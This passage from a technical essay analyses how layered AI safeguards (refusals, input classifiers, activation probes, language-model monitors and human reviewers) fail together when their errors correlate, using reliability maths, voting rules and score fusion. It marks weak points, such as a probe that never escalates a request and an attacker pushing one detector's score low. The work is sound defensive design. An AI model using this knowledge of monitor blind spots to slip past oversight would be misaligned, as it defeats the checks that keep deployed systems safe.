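Five any-flag layers that each miss 5% of items would jointly miss about 3 in 10 million if their errors were independent. Without that assumption, the joint miss rate could be as high as 5%, the same as for a single layer. An all-flag chain of the same layers would miss 22.6% if errors were independent, and between 5% and 25% whatever the correlation. An impressive any-flag estimate therefore depends almost entirely on assuming independence, while an all-flag estimate depends on it relatively little.

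If you know how often each of two layers misses harmful items, measuring the miss rate under one arrangement gives you the miss rate under the other. If each layer misses 10% of harmful items and the chain misses 15% in tests, then $q$ must be 5%, and the same layers would miss 5% under the any-flag rule, not the 1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. Fitch, Oxley and Schubert Kabban, in *Optimal Fusion Rules for Label Fusion of Dependent Classification Systems*, proved a more general version for pairs of classifiers with any number of labels. The terms that describe the classifiers' dependence are the same across a family of combination rules, so knowing them for one rule is enough to predict the results of the others.

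The calculation requires each layer's miss rate across all harmful items, but the second layer's rate can't be measured from a deployed chain's logs.

Li recommends working with the overlap $q$ and using correlation only as a description. Both miss rates can be calculated directly from the overlap, whereas a correlation means little without the miss rates.

### Three or more layers

With more layers, an any-flag stack still fails only when every layer misses, and an all-flag chain still fails when at least one does. But "positively correlated" now needs a stronger definition.

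Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, supplied one while working on the reliability of machines with many components. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if layer $i$ misses an item and 0 if it catches it. The layers' misses are *associated* if

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(F(Z_1,\dots,Z_n),\;G(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\big)\ge 0$$

for every pair of functions $F$ and $G$ that never decrease when another layer misses. In other words, take any two signs of trouble that can only get worse as more layers miss, such as "the first layer misses" and "at least one of the others misses". If the misses are associated, no two such signs are negatively correlated.

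For associated misses, the two-layer result carries over to any number of layers:

$$P(\text{all miss})\;\ge\; p_1p_2\cdots p_n$$

$$P(\text{at least one misses})\;\le\; 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The right-hand sides are the miss rates under independence, so an any-flag stack misses at least as often as it would if its layers were independent, and an all-flag chain misses at most as often. Esary and colleagues proved the underlying inequalities, and Li compared them to show that the same dependence helps a chain and hurts a redundant system.

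To prove the first inequality, let $F$ be 1 when the first layer misses and $G$ be 1 when all the others miss. Their covariance can't be negative, so the probability that every layer misses is at least $p_1$ times the probability that all the others miss. Repeating this step for each remaining layer gives the inequality. If misses are associated, so are catches, and the same argument applied to catches gives the second inequality.

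Esary and colleagues also showed that independent variables are associated, and that quantities that never decrease as associated variables increase are associated too. It follows that the layers' misses are associated in a common model of safeguards, where some harmful items are harder to spot than others, every layer is more likely to miss the harder ones, and nothing else links the layers.

Suppose one harmful item in ten is hard, and each layer misses 41% of the hard items and 1% of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 5% of items overall, and the correlation between any two layers is about 0.30. Under the any-flag rule, three such layers all miss 0.69% of items, 55 times the 0.0125% expected under independence. With two layers, the ratio is only about 7. In an all-flag chain of three layers, at least one layer misses 10.6% of items, compared with 14.3% under independence.

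Association could fail if the features that help an item get past one layer make it easier for another to catch. For instance, heavily encoded text might get past a filter that searches for dangerous words but trigger a classifier that flags unusual formatting.

### Three layers that pairwise correlations can't tell apart

Esary and colleagues showed that two layers are associated if their correlation is zero or more. For three layers, checking every pair isn't enough to establish association. Li proves this with two hypothetical sets of layers. In both sets, each layer misses half of all harmful items and any two layers jointly miss 27%, so every pairwise correlation is 0.08.

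| Of 1,000 harmful items | Independent errors | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer misses | 125 | 270 | 40 |
| Exactly one misses | 375 | 0 | 690 |
| Exactly two miss | 375 | 690 | 0 |
| All three miss | 125 | 40 | 270 |
| Get past an any-flag stack | 125 | 40 | 270 |
| Get past an all-flag chain | 875 | 730 | 960 |

A tester who compared the layers two at a time would find no difference between Set A and Set B. But all three layers fail together on 4% of items in Set A and 27% in Set B, and at least one layer fails on 73% of items in Set A and 96% in Set B. Set A does better than independent layers would under both rules and Set B does worse, so neither set shows the trade-off between the two arrangements.

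Neither set has associated misses. In Set B, the first layer misses 50% of all items but only 37% of the items that at least one other layer misses. Most items in Set B are a weak spot for exactly one layer, which is the worst pattern for a chain. In Set A, the first layer misses only 15% of the items that both other layers miss.

The general formula shows what pairwise measurements leave out. With $t$ for the share of items that all three layers miss,

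$$P(\text{at least one misses})=p_1+p_2+p_3-q_{12}-q_{13}-q_{23}+t$$

Once the miss rates and pairwise overlaps are known, only $t$ can vary, and $t$ is also the any-flag miss rate. Raising it therefore makes both arrangements worse by the same amount. Li derives the exact range that $t$ can take. When every layer has the same miss rate $p$ and every pair has the same overlap $q$, the range simplifies to

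$$\max(0,\;2q-p)\;\le\;t\;\le\;\min(q,\;1-3p+3q)$$

For the layers in the table, the range runs from 0.04 to 0.27, so Sets A and B are its two ends.

Layers that miss half of all harmful items are an extreme case, and the problem is smaller for more accurate layers. If three layers each miss 5% and every pair has a correlation of 0.298, an all-flag chain must miss between 10.0% and 11.7% of harmful items, well below the 14.3% expected if their errors were independent. At this miss rate, any pairwise correlation above about 0.025 guarantees that a three-layer chain misses fewer harmful items than it would with independent errors.

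Pairwise figures offer no such reassurance about accurate any-flag stacks. Given the same figures, the share of items that all three layers miss could be anywhere from 0% to 1.7%, while independence predicts 0.0125%. To find out where a stack falls in that range, a tester has to run all three layers on the same items and count the items that all three miss.

For a chain of two layers, the exact miss rate is the sum of the layers' miss rates minus their overlap. With more layers, subtracting every pairwise overlap gives only a lower bound, which is of little use to anyone who needs to know how high the miss rate could be. For example, if three identical layers miss the same 5% of cases, their miss rates add up to 15%, and so do the three pairwise overlaps. The calculation therefore gives a miss rate of zero, when the true rate is 5%.

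A valid upper bound subtracts fewer overlaps. Choose just enough pairs to link all the layers without forming a loop, which mathematicians call a spanning tree, and subtract only those:

$$P(\text{at least one misses})\;\le\;\sum p_i-\sum_{(i,j)\text{ in tree}}q_{ij}$$

This works because, as layers are added one at a time, the first contributes all its misses and each later layer adds at most the misses it doesn't share with the earlier layer it is linked to. For the three identical layers, the bound is 15% minus two overlaps of 5%, which gives 5% and is exactly right. For four layers with 5% miss rates and correlations of 0.298, subtracting three overlaps gives a bound of 15.0%. Subtracting all six would have given 10.0%.

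### Two votes out of three

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems have long had to choose between the any-flag and all-flag rules, and they often choose something in between. Suppose several sensors watch the pressure in a chemical plant and can shut it down if the pressure gets too high. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, distinguish two main ways such a system can fail. It can fail to act when it should (a missed trip, or miss), or it can act when nothing is wrong (a spurious trip, or false alarm).

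In an earlier article, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2008), the same two engineers write that spurious trips lead to lost production, stress on equipment, and hazards while the plant restarts.

The usual notation gives how many of the sensors must vote to shut the plant down. One-of-two is the any-flag rule, and two-of-two is the all-flag rule. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists both among the process industry's most common arrangements, along with a single sensor and two-of-three. The choice depends on how the equipment tends to fail, how much safety the plant requires, and how frequent and costly spurious trips are.

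A system's physical layout can be misleading. NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, a textbook chapter, describes three valves placed one after another in the same pipe. Any one of them can stop the flow, so for that purpose they follow a one-of-three rule, even though they look like a chain.

Suppose that each sensor misses 5% of dangerous conditions and wrongly calls for a shutdown on 5% of safe occasions. (Engineers usually count spurious trips per year, but a share makes the comparison easier.)

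| Arrangement | Missed trips, independent errors | Spurious trips, independent errors | Either kind, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One-of-two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Two-of-two | 9.75% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Two-of-three | 0.725% | 0.725% | 5% |

Trade literature tends to describe these arrangements as though the errors were independent. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo2 Voting Architecture*, a forum post, describes a two-of-two system as twice as likely as a single device to fail on demand. At a 5% miss rate, that is nearly right for independent errors, but the factor falls to about 1.7 with a correlation of 0.298 and to 1 if the sensors always fail together. PTQ (2024), a refining magazine, describes a one-of-two system as much better at avoiding missed trips but not much better at avoiding spurious ones. It can't be any better at avoiding spurious trips, since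 either sensor can cause one alone.

Two-of-three voting misses a dangerous condition when at least two sensors do. With independent errors and equal miss rates, the probability is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

which is 0.00725 when $p$ is 0.05. The formula for spurious trips is the same, so voting improves on a single sensor in both respects, and its preferences don't reverse between harmful and harmless items. In this example, independent errors are far better than identical ones for both. If the three sensors had the hard and easy items described earlier, two-of-three voting would miss 3.7%, about five times what independence predicts.

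Voting helps only while each sensor is right more often than not. If conditions worsen until each sensor misses 60% of dangerous events, two-of-three voting with independent errors misses 64.8%. Three sensors that always err together would miss 60%, so correlation now helps.

Voting also explains what happened to the fixed sum. An item that two layers miss contributes two to the total number of misses. It also gets past two of the three possible rules, all-flag and two-of-three. The same matching holds for items with no misses, one, or three. So for any three layers, whatever their correlations,

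$$\text{any-flag miss rate}+\text{two-of-three miss rate}+\text{all-flag miss rate}=p_1+p_2+p_3$$

In Li's example, Set A does better than independent errors under both the any-flag and all-flag rules, but worse under two-of-three voting, where it misses 73% of items compared with 50% for independent errors. Set B does worst under the first two rules but misses only 27% under voting. Which set is better therefore depends on how the pipeline combines the layers' verdicts.

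A standard way for shutdown engineers to allow for shared failures is to estimate a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) compiles beta factors for the petroleum industry from operating experience, along with checklists for particular kinds of equipment.

If each of three sensors misses one dangerous condition in 1,000 and the beta factor is 10%, all three fail together from a shared cause once in 10,000 dangerous conditions. Two of them fail independently only about once in 400,000. If the sensors were better but the beta factor stayed the same, shared causes would account for an even larger share of joint failures, so the extra sensors would add less than the independence formula suggests.

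A broken sensor can change which correlation is helpful. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that a two-of-three system can survive one failure of either kind, but its voting rule changes. If one sensor gets stuck calling for a shutdown, only one more vote is needed, so the remaining two follow the any-flag rule. If it gets stuck silent, both of the others have to vote for a shutdown, so they follow the all-flag rule. With a silent sensor and independent errors, the system's miss rate rises from 0.725% to 9.75%. If the two working sensors missed the same conditions, the miss rate would be only 5%, although that overlap would have made the system less safe before the breakdown.

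## What does a pipeline need when it mixes both arrangements?

Most pipelines contain both any-flag and all-flag steps, so advice about a single pair of layers isn't enough to design the whole pipeline. For example, a chatbot might have three defences. Its trained refusal misses 20% of harmful requests. An input classifier, which can block a request by itself, misses 10%. The third is an escalation chain, in which a probe passes what it flags to a language-model monitor, and the monitor passes what it flags to a human reviewer, who decides. If each stage of the chain judged every harmful request, the probe would miss 5%, the monitor 5% and the human 10%.

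A harmful request gets through only if all three defences fail, and the chain fails if any of its stages does:

$$\text{harm} = \text{refusal misses AND classifier misses AND (probe OR monitor OR human misses)}$$

Of 100,000 harmful requests, the refusal misses 20,000. If the classifier's errors are independent of the refusal's, the classifier misses 2,000 of those, and only the chain can stop them. How many it stops depends on how much its misses overlap with those of the refusal and the classifier.

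| Where the chain's misses fall | Chain's miss rate on all harmful requests | Of the 2,000, stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers independent | 18.8% | 1,624 | 376 (0.38%) |
| Probe's and monitor's blind spots inside the human's | 10% | 1,800 | 200 (0.2%) |
| Human misses exactly what the classifier misses, stages otherwise independent | 18.8% | 0 | 2,000 (2%) |

In the first row, the stages' success rates multiply, so the chain works on $0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.9$, or 81.2%, of harmful requests and fails on 18.8% of the 2,000. In the second row, the stages' failures overlap as much as they can, so the chain fails only as often as its weakest stage.

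The chain has the same miss rate in the third row as in the first, so testing it alone would show no difference. But more than five times as many harmful requests get through the pipeline in the third row, because the chain now misses every harmful request that the classifier misses, and those are the ones the pipeline needs it to catch.

### Overlap within a chain, difference between branches

The rule for misses is therefore that they should overlap within a chain and differ between branches. (A single layer that can stop a request alone, such as the refusal, counts as a branch here.)

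Having misses differ between branches matters more than having them overlap inside the chain. Overlap inside the chain can cut the number of requests that get through from 376 to 200 at best, because the human alone still misses 10%. Difference between branches could cut it to zero, even with a chain that missed 18.8% of harmful requests overall, if the chain caught everything that the classifier missed. Overlap between branches can also do far more damage than scattered misses within a chain. If the refusal also missed everything that the classifier missed, 10,000 requests would get past both, and in the third row's arrangement all of them would get past the chain too.

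Misses within the chain also have to overlap on the harmful requests that get past the refusal and the classifier, because only those requests affect how much harm gets through. The probe and the monitor might miss the same ordinary harmful requests but different ones among the disguised requests that get past the other two layers. The overlap on ordinary requests could then make the chain look better in a test without helping the pipeline.

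Data storage offers a precedent for the whole rule that copies which can replace each other should fail separately, while files that a task needs together should fail together. Suppose a task needs two files, each stored as two copies, on machines that each fail 10% of the time. The task can use either copy of a file but needs both files, so the logic is an AND of two ORs. If one machine holds both copies of one file and a second machine holds both copies of the other, the task fails 19% of the time. Spreading the four copies over four machines lowers that to 2%. The best arrangement puts a copy of each file on each of two machines and fails 1% of the time.

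*Availability of Multi-Object Operations* (Yu, Gibbons and Nath, 2006) found that where copies are placed matters a great deal at scale. On a standard database benchmark, some popular placements left less than 50% of tasks able to run, even though each object was available 99.999% of the time. Other placements with the same number of copies reached 99.97%. For tasks that needed every object, the best method was to divide the objects into groups and copy each whole group onto the same few machines. Random placement was best for tasks that could do without some objects, such as computing an average, so no placement was best for both kinds of task.

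The rule also applies to nested brackets. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a screen for cyberattacks and faults in water networks that starts an escalation chain with an any-flag step. A fast screen can dismiss a reading as benign only if a second screen agrees. Otherwise, a language model reviews the reading. The design reflects a judgement that dismissing a real attack or fault is the worst mistake. OpenAI's paired topic classifiers follow the same pattern, since either can send a conversation to the reasoning monitor.

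In the chatbot example, suppose a second probe, which also misses 5%, could escalate requests by itself. If the two probes' errors were independent, together they would miss 0.25%, and the requests getting through would fall from 376 to 294. If the second probe were a copy of the first, 376 would still get through. The two probes should therefore miss different requests, even though successive stages of the chain they belong to should miss the same ones.

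### The same base model, in different places

Suppose a developer can build the monitor on a base model that other layers already use. As an extreme case, assume that sharing a base model puts the smaller blind spot wholly inside the larger one, or makes the two identical if they are the same size, and that everything else stays independent.

| Layers that share a base model | Harmful requests that get through, of 100,000 |
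|---|---|
| None | 376 |
| Probe and monitor | 290 |
| Refusal and monitor | 718 |
| Input classifier and monitor | 1,145 |
| Input classifier, probe and monitor | 1,100 |
| Refusal, probe and monitor | 650 |

Shared misses between the probe and the monitor help, because if one would miss a request anyway, the other missing it too lets nothing more through. The harm triples, however, if the monitor shares its misses with the input classifier. The monitor misses only 5% of harmful requests, but all of these are among the 10% that the classifier misses, so the monitor fails on half of the harmful requests that get past the classifier.

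When the input classifier, the probe and the monitor share one base model, both effects occur, but they don't cancel out. The overlap between the probe and the monitor saves 45 of the 1,145 requests, and the overlap with the classifier still does nearly all its damage.

The favourable second row may be hard to get because a probe reads the activations of the model it protects, which is also the model that refuses. A monitor built on the same base model may share blind spots with both the probe and the refusal, which would put the pipeline in the last row, at 650.

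That is a worst case. A probe may still work when the refusal fails, because a jailbreak may change how a model responds to a request while the model's activations still show what the request is about. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, gives some evidence for this. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract such material, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The test counted answers with harmful content and excluded refusals, so the probe was catching attacks that the model had failed to refuse.

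### False alarms pull the chain the other way

Harmless requests show why nobody should build a chain by running the same model twice. The analysis so far would favor doing so, because it found that the best chain is one whose stages miss the same requests, and repeating a model is the easiest way to achieve that.

Suppose the probe and the monitor each wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests. Both will flag the same harmless request 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the monitor is a copy of the probe.

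The next table shows how many requests would reach the human reviewer on a hypothetical day with a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones.

| Errors of probe and monitor | Harmful requests in the queue | Harmless requests in the queue | Harmful share of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in both groups | about 902 | 2,500 | 27% |
| Identical in both groups | 950 | 50,000 | 2% |
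| Same misses, independent false alarms | 950 | 2,500 | 28% |

Moving from independent to identical stages sends about 48 more harmful requests and 47,500 more harmless ones to the reviewer, or about 1,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. When harmful requests are this rare, a developer who can control only one of the two correlations in a chain should usually keep the stages' false alarms independent. The last row shows the combination to aim for.

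*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, a chain that judges whether attempted jailbreaks succeeded. A pattern-matching scorer first flags 90% of real successes but also 30% of failures, often because a refusal quotes the harmful phrase. A language-model judge, which flags 85% of successes and 10% of failures, then checks what the scorer flagged. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the scorer flags 330, of which only 45 are real successes. If the two make errors independently, the judge keeps about 38 of the 45 and removes about 256 of the 285 false alarms. This raises the share of flags that are correct from 14% to 57%.

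These are calculations from assumed error rates, and they depend on the judge clearing the scorer's mistakes. Noumi and colleagues warn that if both stages are prompts to the same model, the result is "one detector with extra latency". They recommend that the second stage use a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a rule-based check of something the first model can't fake.

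The calculation leaves out the real successes that the chain rejects. With independent errors, the chain finds only 76.5% of real successes, whereas the scorer alone finds 90%. If the judge also missed every success the scorer misses, the chain would find 85%. A very different second stage may remove more false alarms but also reject more real successes.

The same issue arises for AI agents that are about to disclose confidential data. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) recommends a lightweight detector that escalates suspicious calls to a reviewer with different information, since looking at the same input twice adds little. The reviewer could be a person or a more capable model, or the system could check the agent's draft reply before sending it. This is sound advice for clearing false alarms, but to avoid misses it would be safer for the reviewer to see the detector's information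 as well. A reviewer who sees only the draft reply might clear a call that the detector had good reason to flag from the agent's activations, and would be less likely to do so after seeing what triggered the detector.

Both preferences reverse between branches, which follow the any-flag rule. Ideally, the monitor would miss the same requests as the probe but raise different false alarms. Compared with the input classifier, it would miss different requests but raise the same false alarms.

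### Can a chain have both?

It is mathematically possible for the layers in a chain to have overlapping misses and separate false alarms, but whether anyone can build classifiers that way has to be tested.

An experiment published in 2005 on face verification, the task of deciding whether a person is who they claim to be, is direct evidence that it can work. The system used the all-flag rule, accepting a claim only if every classifier accepted it. The researchers first derived which kind of dependence would make the rule do better than it does with independent classifiers. They then tried to produce that dependence by training the classifiers on different partitions of the training data, and tested the result on the AR face database, a standard collection of photographs.

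Accepting a person here corresponds to flagging an item in a safety chain. The genuine person is the item that should be flagged, so rejecting them is a miss and accepting an impostor is a false alarm.

| | Misses (genuine people rejected) | False alarms (impostors accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers designed without regard to the all-flag rule | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Classifiers designed for the all-flag rule | 2.4% | 3.3% |

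Misses fell by more than a third and false alarms by almost a quarter. The drop in both matters because simply moving a threshold would have lowered one and raised the other. But the combined figures don't show how much of the gain came from where the errors occurred and how much from better individual classifiers. The result also comes from one set of photographs, whose subjects weren't trying to find poses that would fool every classifier.

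In *On Using Nearly-Independent Feature Families for High Precision and Confidence*, Madani, Georg and Ross (2012) tried to keep classifiers from making the same false alarms by using different kinds of evidence. They wanted to recognise which of 30 computer games a YouTube video showed, and to be right at least 99% of the time when they named one. They trained one classifier on sound and another on images. Different kinds of evidence tend to be misleading in different cases. For example, the words "Prince of Persia" in a title could refer to a film or a game, but the images would show which.

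They compared two ratios. The first is how many times as often both classifiers wrongly flag the same video as they would if those errors were independent. The second is how many times as often both flag the same video, rightly or wrongly, as they would if their flags were independent. If the first ratio is no larger than the second, the share of joint flags that are wrong is at most the product of the two classifiers' individual shares of wrong flags. For example, if 10% of each classifier's flags are wrong, at most 1% of their joint flags are wrong.

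In the tests, false alarms often coincided more than chance would predict, even between sound and images, but the first ratio was still smaller than the second. Combining the two classifiers' outputs could more than double the number of videos identified at 99% precision, compared with one classifier trained on all the evidence.

This supports half of what a chain needs. The second ratio mixes true and false flags, so it can be high even if the classifiers' misses don't overlap. Suppose 3% of videos show a certain game, and each classifier finds half of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, with errors independent within each group. Both would flag the same video 19 times as often as expected if their flags were independent overall, because both are more likely to flag videos that show the game. The ratios therefore give reason to trust joint flags but don't establish that the two classifiers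 missed the same videos.

Figures from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest how much a cyberattack safeguard could gain if its two layers raised false alarms on different prompts. On harmless security questions that superficially resembled attacks, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash raised false alarms on 14.1% and the probe on 6.7%. A chain that flags a question only when both do would wrongly flag 0.9% of them if the errors were independent, but 6.7% if Flash were also wrong about every question that misled the probe. On ordinary short prompts, Flash had the lower false alarm rate, at 0.3% against the probe's 0.7%. This suggests that different things mislead them, but only a count of shared false alarms could confirm it.

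AI monitors can also share one kind of error without sharing the other. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that the groups of payment-approval monitors whose wrong approvals coincided were different from the groups whose wrong blocks coincided.

### Adding scores instead of requiring flags

Another option is to add the layers' scores and apply one threshold to the total, instead of having each layer make a yes-or-no decision. Most classifiers produce a score and then compare it with a threshold, which discards information about how close the decision was.

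Suppose two equally good detectors judge every item. Each scores harmful items higher on average than harmless ones, with some random noise. We scale the scores so that each detector's noise has a standard deviation of 1. A detector's signal-detection *sensitivity*, $d$, is then the gap between its average scores for harmful and harmless items. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two detectors' noise.

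Adding the scores doubles the gap, to $2d$. The variance of the total noise is $1+1+2\rho$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$d_{\text{combined}}=\frac{2d}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}}=d\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

With independent noise, the combined detector is 1.41 times as sensitive as either detector alone. With identical noise, it is no better than one.

The next table applies this to two detectors that would each miss 5% of harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The calculation assumes normally distributed noise and a combined threshold midway between the two averages.

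| Noise correlation | Sensitivity relative to one detector | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Lower correlation now reduces both kinds of error, so a designer can look for detectors whose noise is as different as possible. The detectors no longer need to fail together on harmful items and separately on harmless ones.

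Adding the detectors' scores can also work better than requiring two flags. With independent noise, the all-flag pair has 0.25% false alarms and 9.75% misses. With its threshold raised to give the same false alarm rate, the combined detector misses only 3.2%. It misses less because a very high score from one detector can make up for a score just under the threshold from the other, whereas the all-flag pair would let that harmful item through.

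The noise correlation $\rho$ differs from the error correlation $r$ of the earlier formulas. Two detectors that each err on 5% of items and have a noise correlation of 0.3 would have an error correlation of about 0.10, because moderately correlated noise doesn't often push both scores across their thresholds at once. Using a measured error correlation as $\rho$ in the new formula would therefore overstate the benefit of adding scores.

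Positively correlated noise limits how much adding detectors can help. For $n$ equal detectors, the same derivation gives a sensitivity of $d\sqrt{n/(1+(n-1)\rho)}$, which cannot exceed $d/\sqrt{\rho}$ when the correlation $\rho$ is positive. At a noise correlation of 0.3, no number of detectors can exceed 1.83 times the sensitivity of one. Neuroscientists have used similar reasoning to explain why an animal's whole visual system is sometimes no better at detecting a faint signal than one of its neurons. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* explains that pooling independent signals would steadily improve detection, but shared noise limits the gain.

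The formula also assumes that the detectors are equally good and that no attacker controls the noise. Under the any-flag rule, one confident detection is enough, but adding scores loses that advantage. If an attacker finds a way to push one detector's score very low, that score can outweigh a clear warning from the other. Plain averaging may also not be the best rule when the detectors differ in quality. In biometrics, Veeramachaneni, Osadciw and colleagues (2008), in *Decision-Level Fusion Strategies for Correlated Biometric Classifiers*, kept yes-or-no verdicts but chose the classifiers' thresholds and the rule for combining them together. On correlated classifiers, this method performed well against both simple averaging and a method that fixed the thresholds first. A developer who has to keep an escalation chain can similarly tune each stage's threshold to improve the whole chain.

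### What the first stage can still lose

Anthropic's system combines addition with escalation. Cunningham and colleagues first built an ordinary two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier passed about 10% of exchanges to a larger one. In the production version, a probe checks every exchange while the model writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is

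$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system flags any exchange whose final score is above zero. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a weighted sum of 0.65, so the system flags the exchange, although a chain that needed both scores to be positive would let it pass. If the classifier score were −4, the weighted sum would be −0.7 and the exchange would pass, although a rule that flags when either score is positive would have stopped it.

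Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let fewer attacks through than combining that classifier with a smaller one. They attribute this to the probe using different signals, since its scores agreed less closely with the Haiku-based classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. In a strict chain, weaker agreement on harmful exchanges would tend to mean more misses, but it helps here because the system adds the scores. The results somewhat overstate how well the combinations perform, because the researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used for testing. For the best pair, though, equal weights did nearly as well.

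In a trial on live traffic between December 2025 and January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The other 94.5% never received a second score. Adding the two scores keeps the classifier from clearing an exchange on its own, but the probe still can. If the probe scores a harmful exchange below the escalation threshold, the exchange gets through, however high the classifier would have scored it. Fanshawe and colleagues warn of the same problem in medicine, where a patient missed by an insensitive first test never gets the better second one.

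With the idealised 5% detectors (these aren't Anthropic's error rates), a first detector that escalates 5.5% of harmless items misses about 4.5% of harmful ones. That is already more than the 3.2% that the two detectors would miss if both scored everything and together wrongly flagged 0.25% of harmless items. If the first detector escalates 20% of harmless items, it misses only 0.7% of harmful ones, but the second detector has to run nearly four times as often.

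Overlapping misses are therefore still preferable at the escalation threshold, because a harmful item that the first stage fails to escalate is a loss only if the second stage could have helped to catch it. For items above the threshold, independent noise is better. With a lower threshold, the first stage misses fewer harmful items and more items are judged by the two stages' added scores, but the pipeline uses more computing.

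*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) selects conversations for the second check differently. A probe scores every conversation, and a classifier that needs more compute scores only those nearest the middle of the probe's ranking. The system averages the two scores for that middle group and keeps the probe's score for the rest, so it accepts the probe's confident flags without confirmation. Conversations with low probe scores still get no second check. The researchers also tried taking the higher of the two scores and replacing the probe's score with the classifier's, but averaging worked most consistently. Where harmful requests are rare, almost all those in the middle of the ranking are harmless, so a live service would have to centre the second check on higher scores.

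If the chatbot pipeline added the probe's and the monitor's scores, blocking a harmful request would still depend on three strict requirements. The probe must score the request high enough for it to reach the monitor, the combined score must be high enough for it to reach the human, and the human must judge it harmful. The developer could remove the human's veto in some cases by letting a high enough combined score block the request without review.

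## Where does correlation between layers come from, and can designers choose it?

Two layers can miss the same harmful items even if their designers never met, because some items are hard for anyone to recognise. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and using the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that even programs written in isolation should be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

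### Some items are hard for every layer

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so $0.5\times0.4^2+0.5\times0.6^2$, or 26%, of the time, because both respond to the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

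For safety layers, the condition is the item. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that layer A misses harmful item $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the same for layer B. (A finished classifier may give the same verdict on an item every time. The probability then covers the different ways its training could have turned out.) Suppose that on any given item the two layers err independently, so that both miss it with probability $\theta_A(x)\theta_B(x)$. If $P(x)$ is the share of harmful traffic that item $x$ makes up, the joint miss rate is

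$$q=\sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$$

This is the average of a product, which equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. With $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ for the layers' overall miss rates,

$$\text{joint miss rate}=Q_AQ_B+\mathrm{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this equation to pairs of programs that detect intruders on a network. The covariance equals the correction for shared errors in the earlier formula, $r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$, and explains that correction in terms of difficulty. It is positive when items that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

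If both layers come from the same development process, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the same function, and the covariance becomes its variance, which can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that this variance is zero only if every item is equally hard, apart from items that never come up. The covariance therefore depends on how much difficulty varies, even when the average difficulty is very low. In one of their hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any programmer's version, and even the hardest inputs cause only one version in ten to fail. Two such versions would still fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five under independence.

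The same reasoning applies to running one monitor twice. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000) that repeating a fault-finding method finds fewer faults than independence would suggest, even if each run is a fresh random attempt. A fault that the first run misses is probably hard for that method to detect. So if a language-model monitor's answers vary between runs, a second run would catch fewer of the first run's misses than the monitor's overall miss rate suggests.

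### Hard for one layer, easy for the other

Items that are hard for one layer need not be hard for a layer produced by a different process. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They showed that the covariance can then be negative, so two programs could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

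Suppose half of all harmful requests concern cybersecurity and half concern biology. Layer A misses 18% of the cybersecurity requests and 2% of the biology requests, or 10% overall. The table compares three candidates for layer B, each of which also misses 10% overall. The layers' errors are independent within each subject.

| Layer B misses | Covariance | Get past an any-flag pair | Get past an all-flag pair |
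|---|---|---|---|
| 18% of cybersecurity, 2% of biology | 0.0064 | 1.64% | 18.36% |
| 10% of each | 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 2% of cybersecurity, 18% of biology | −0.0064 | 0.36% | 19.64% |

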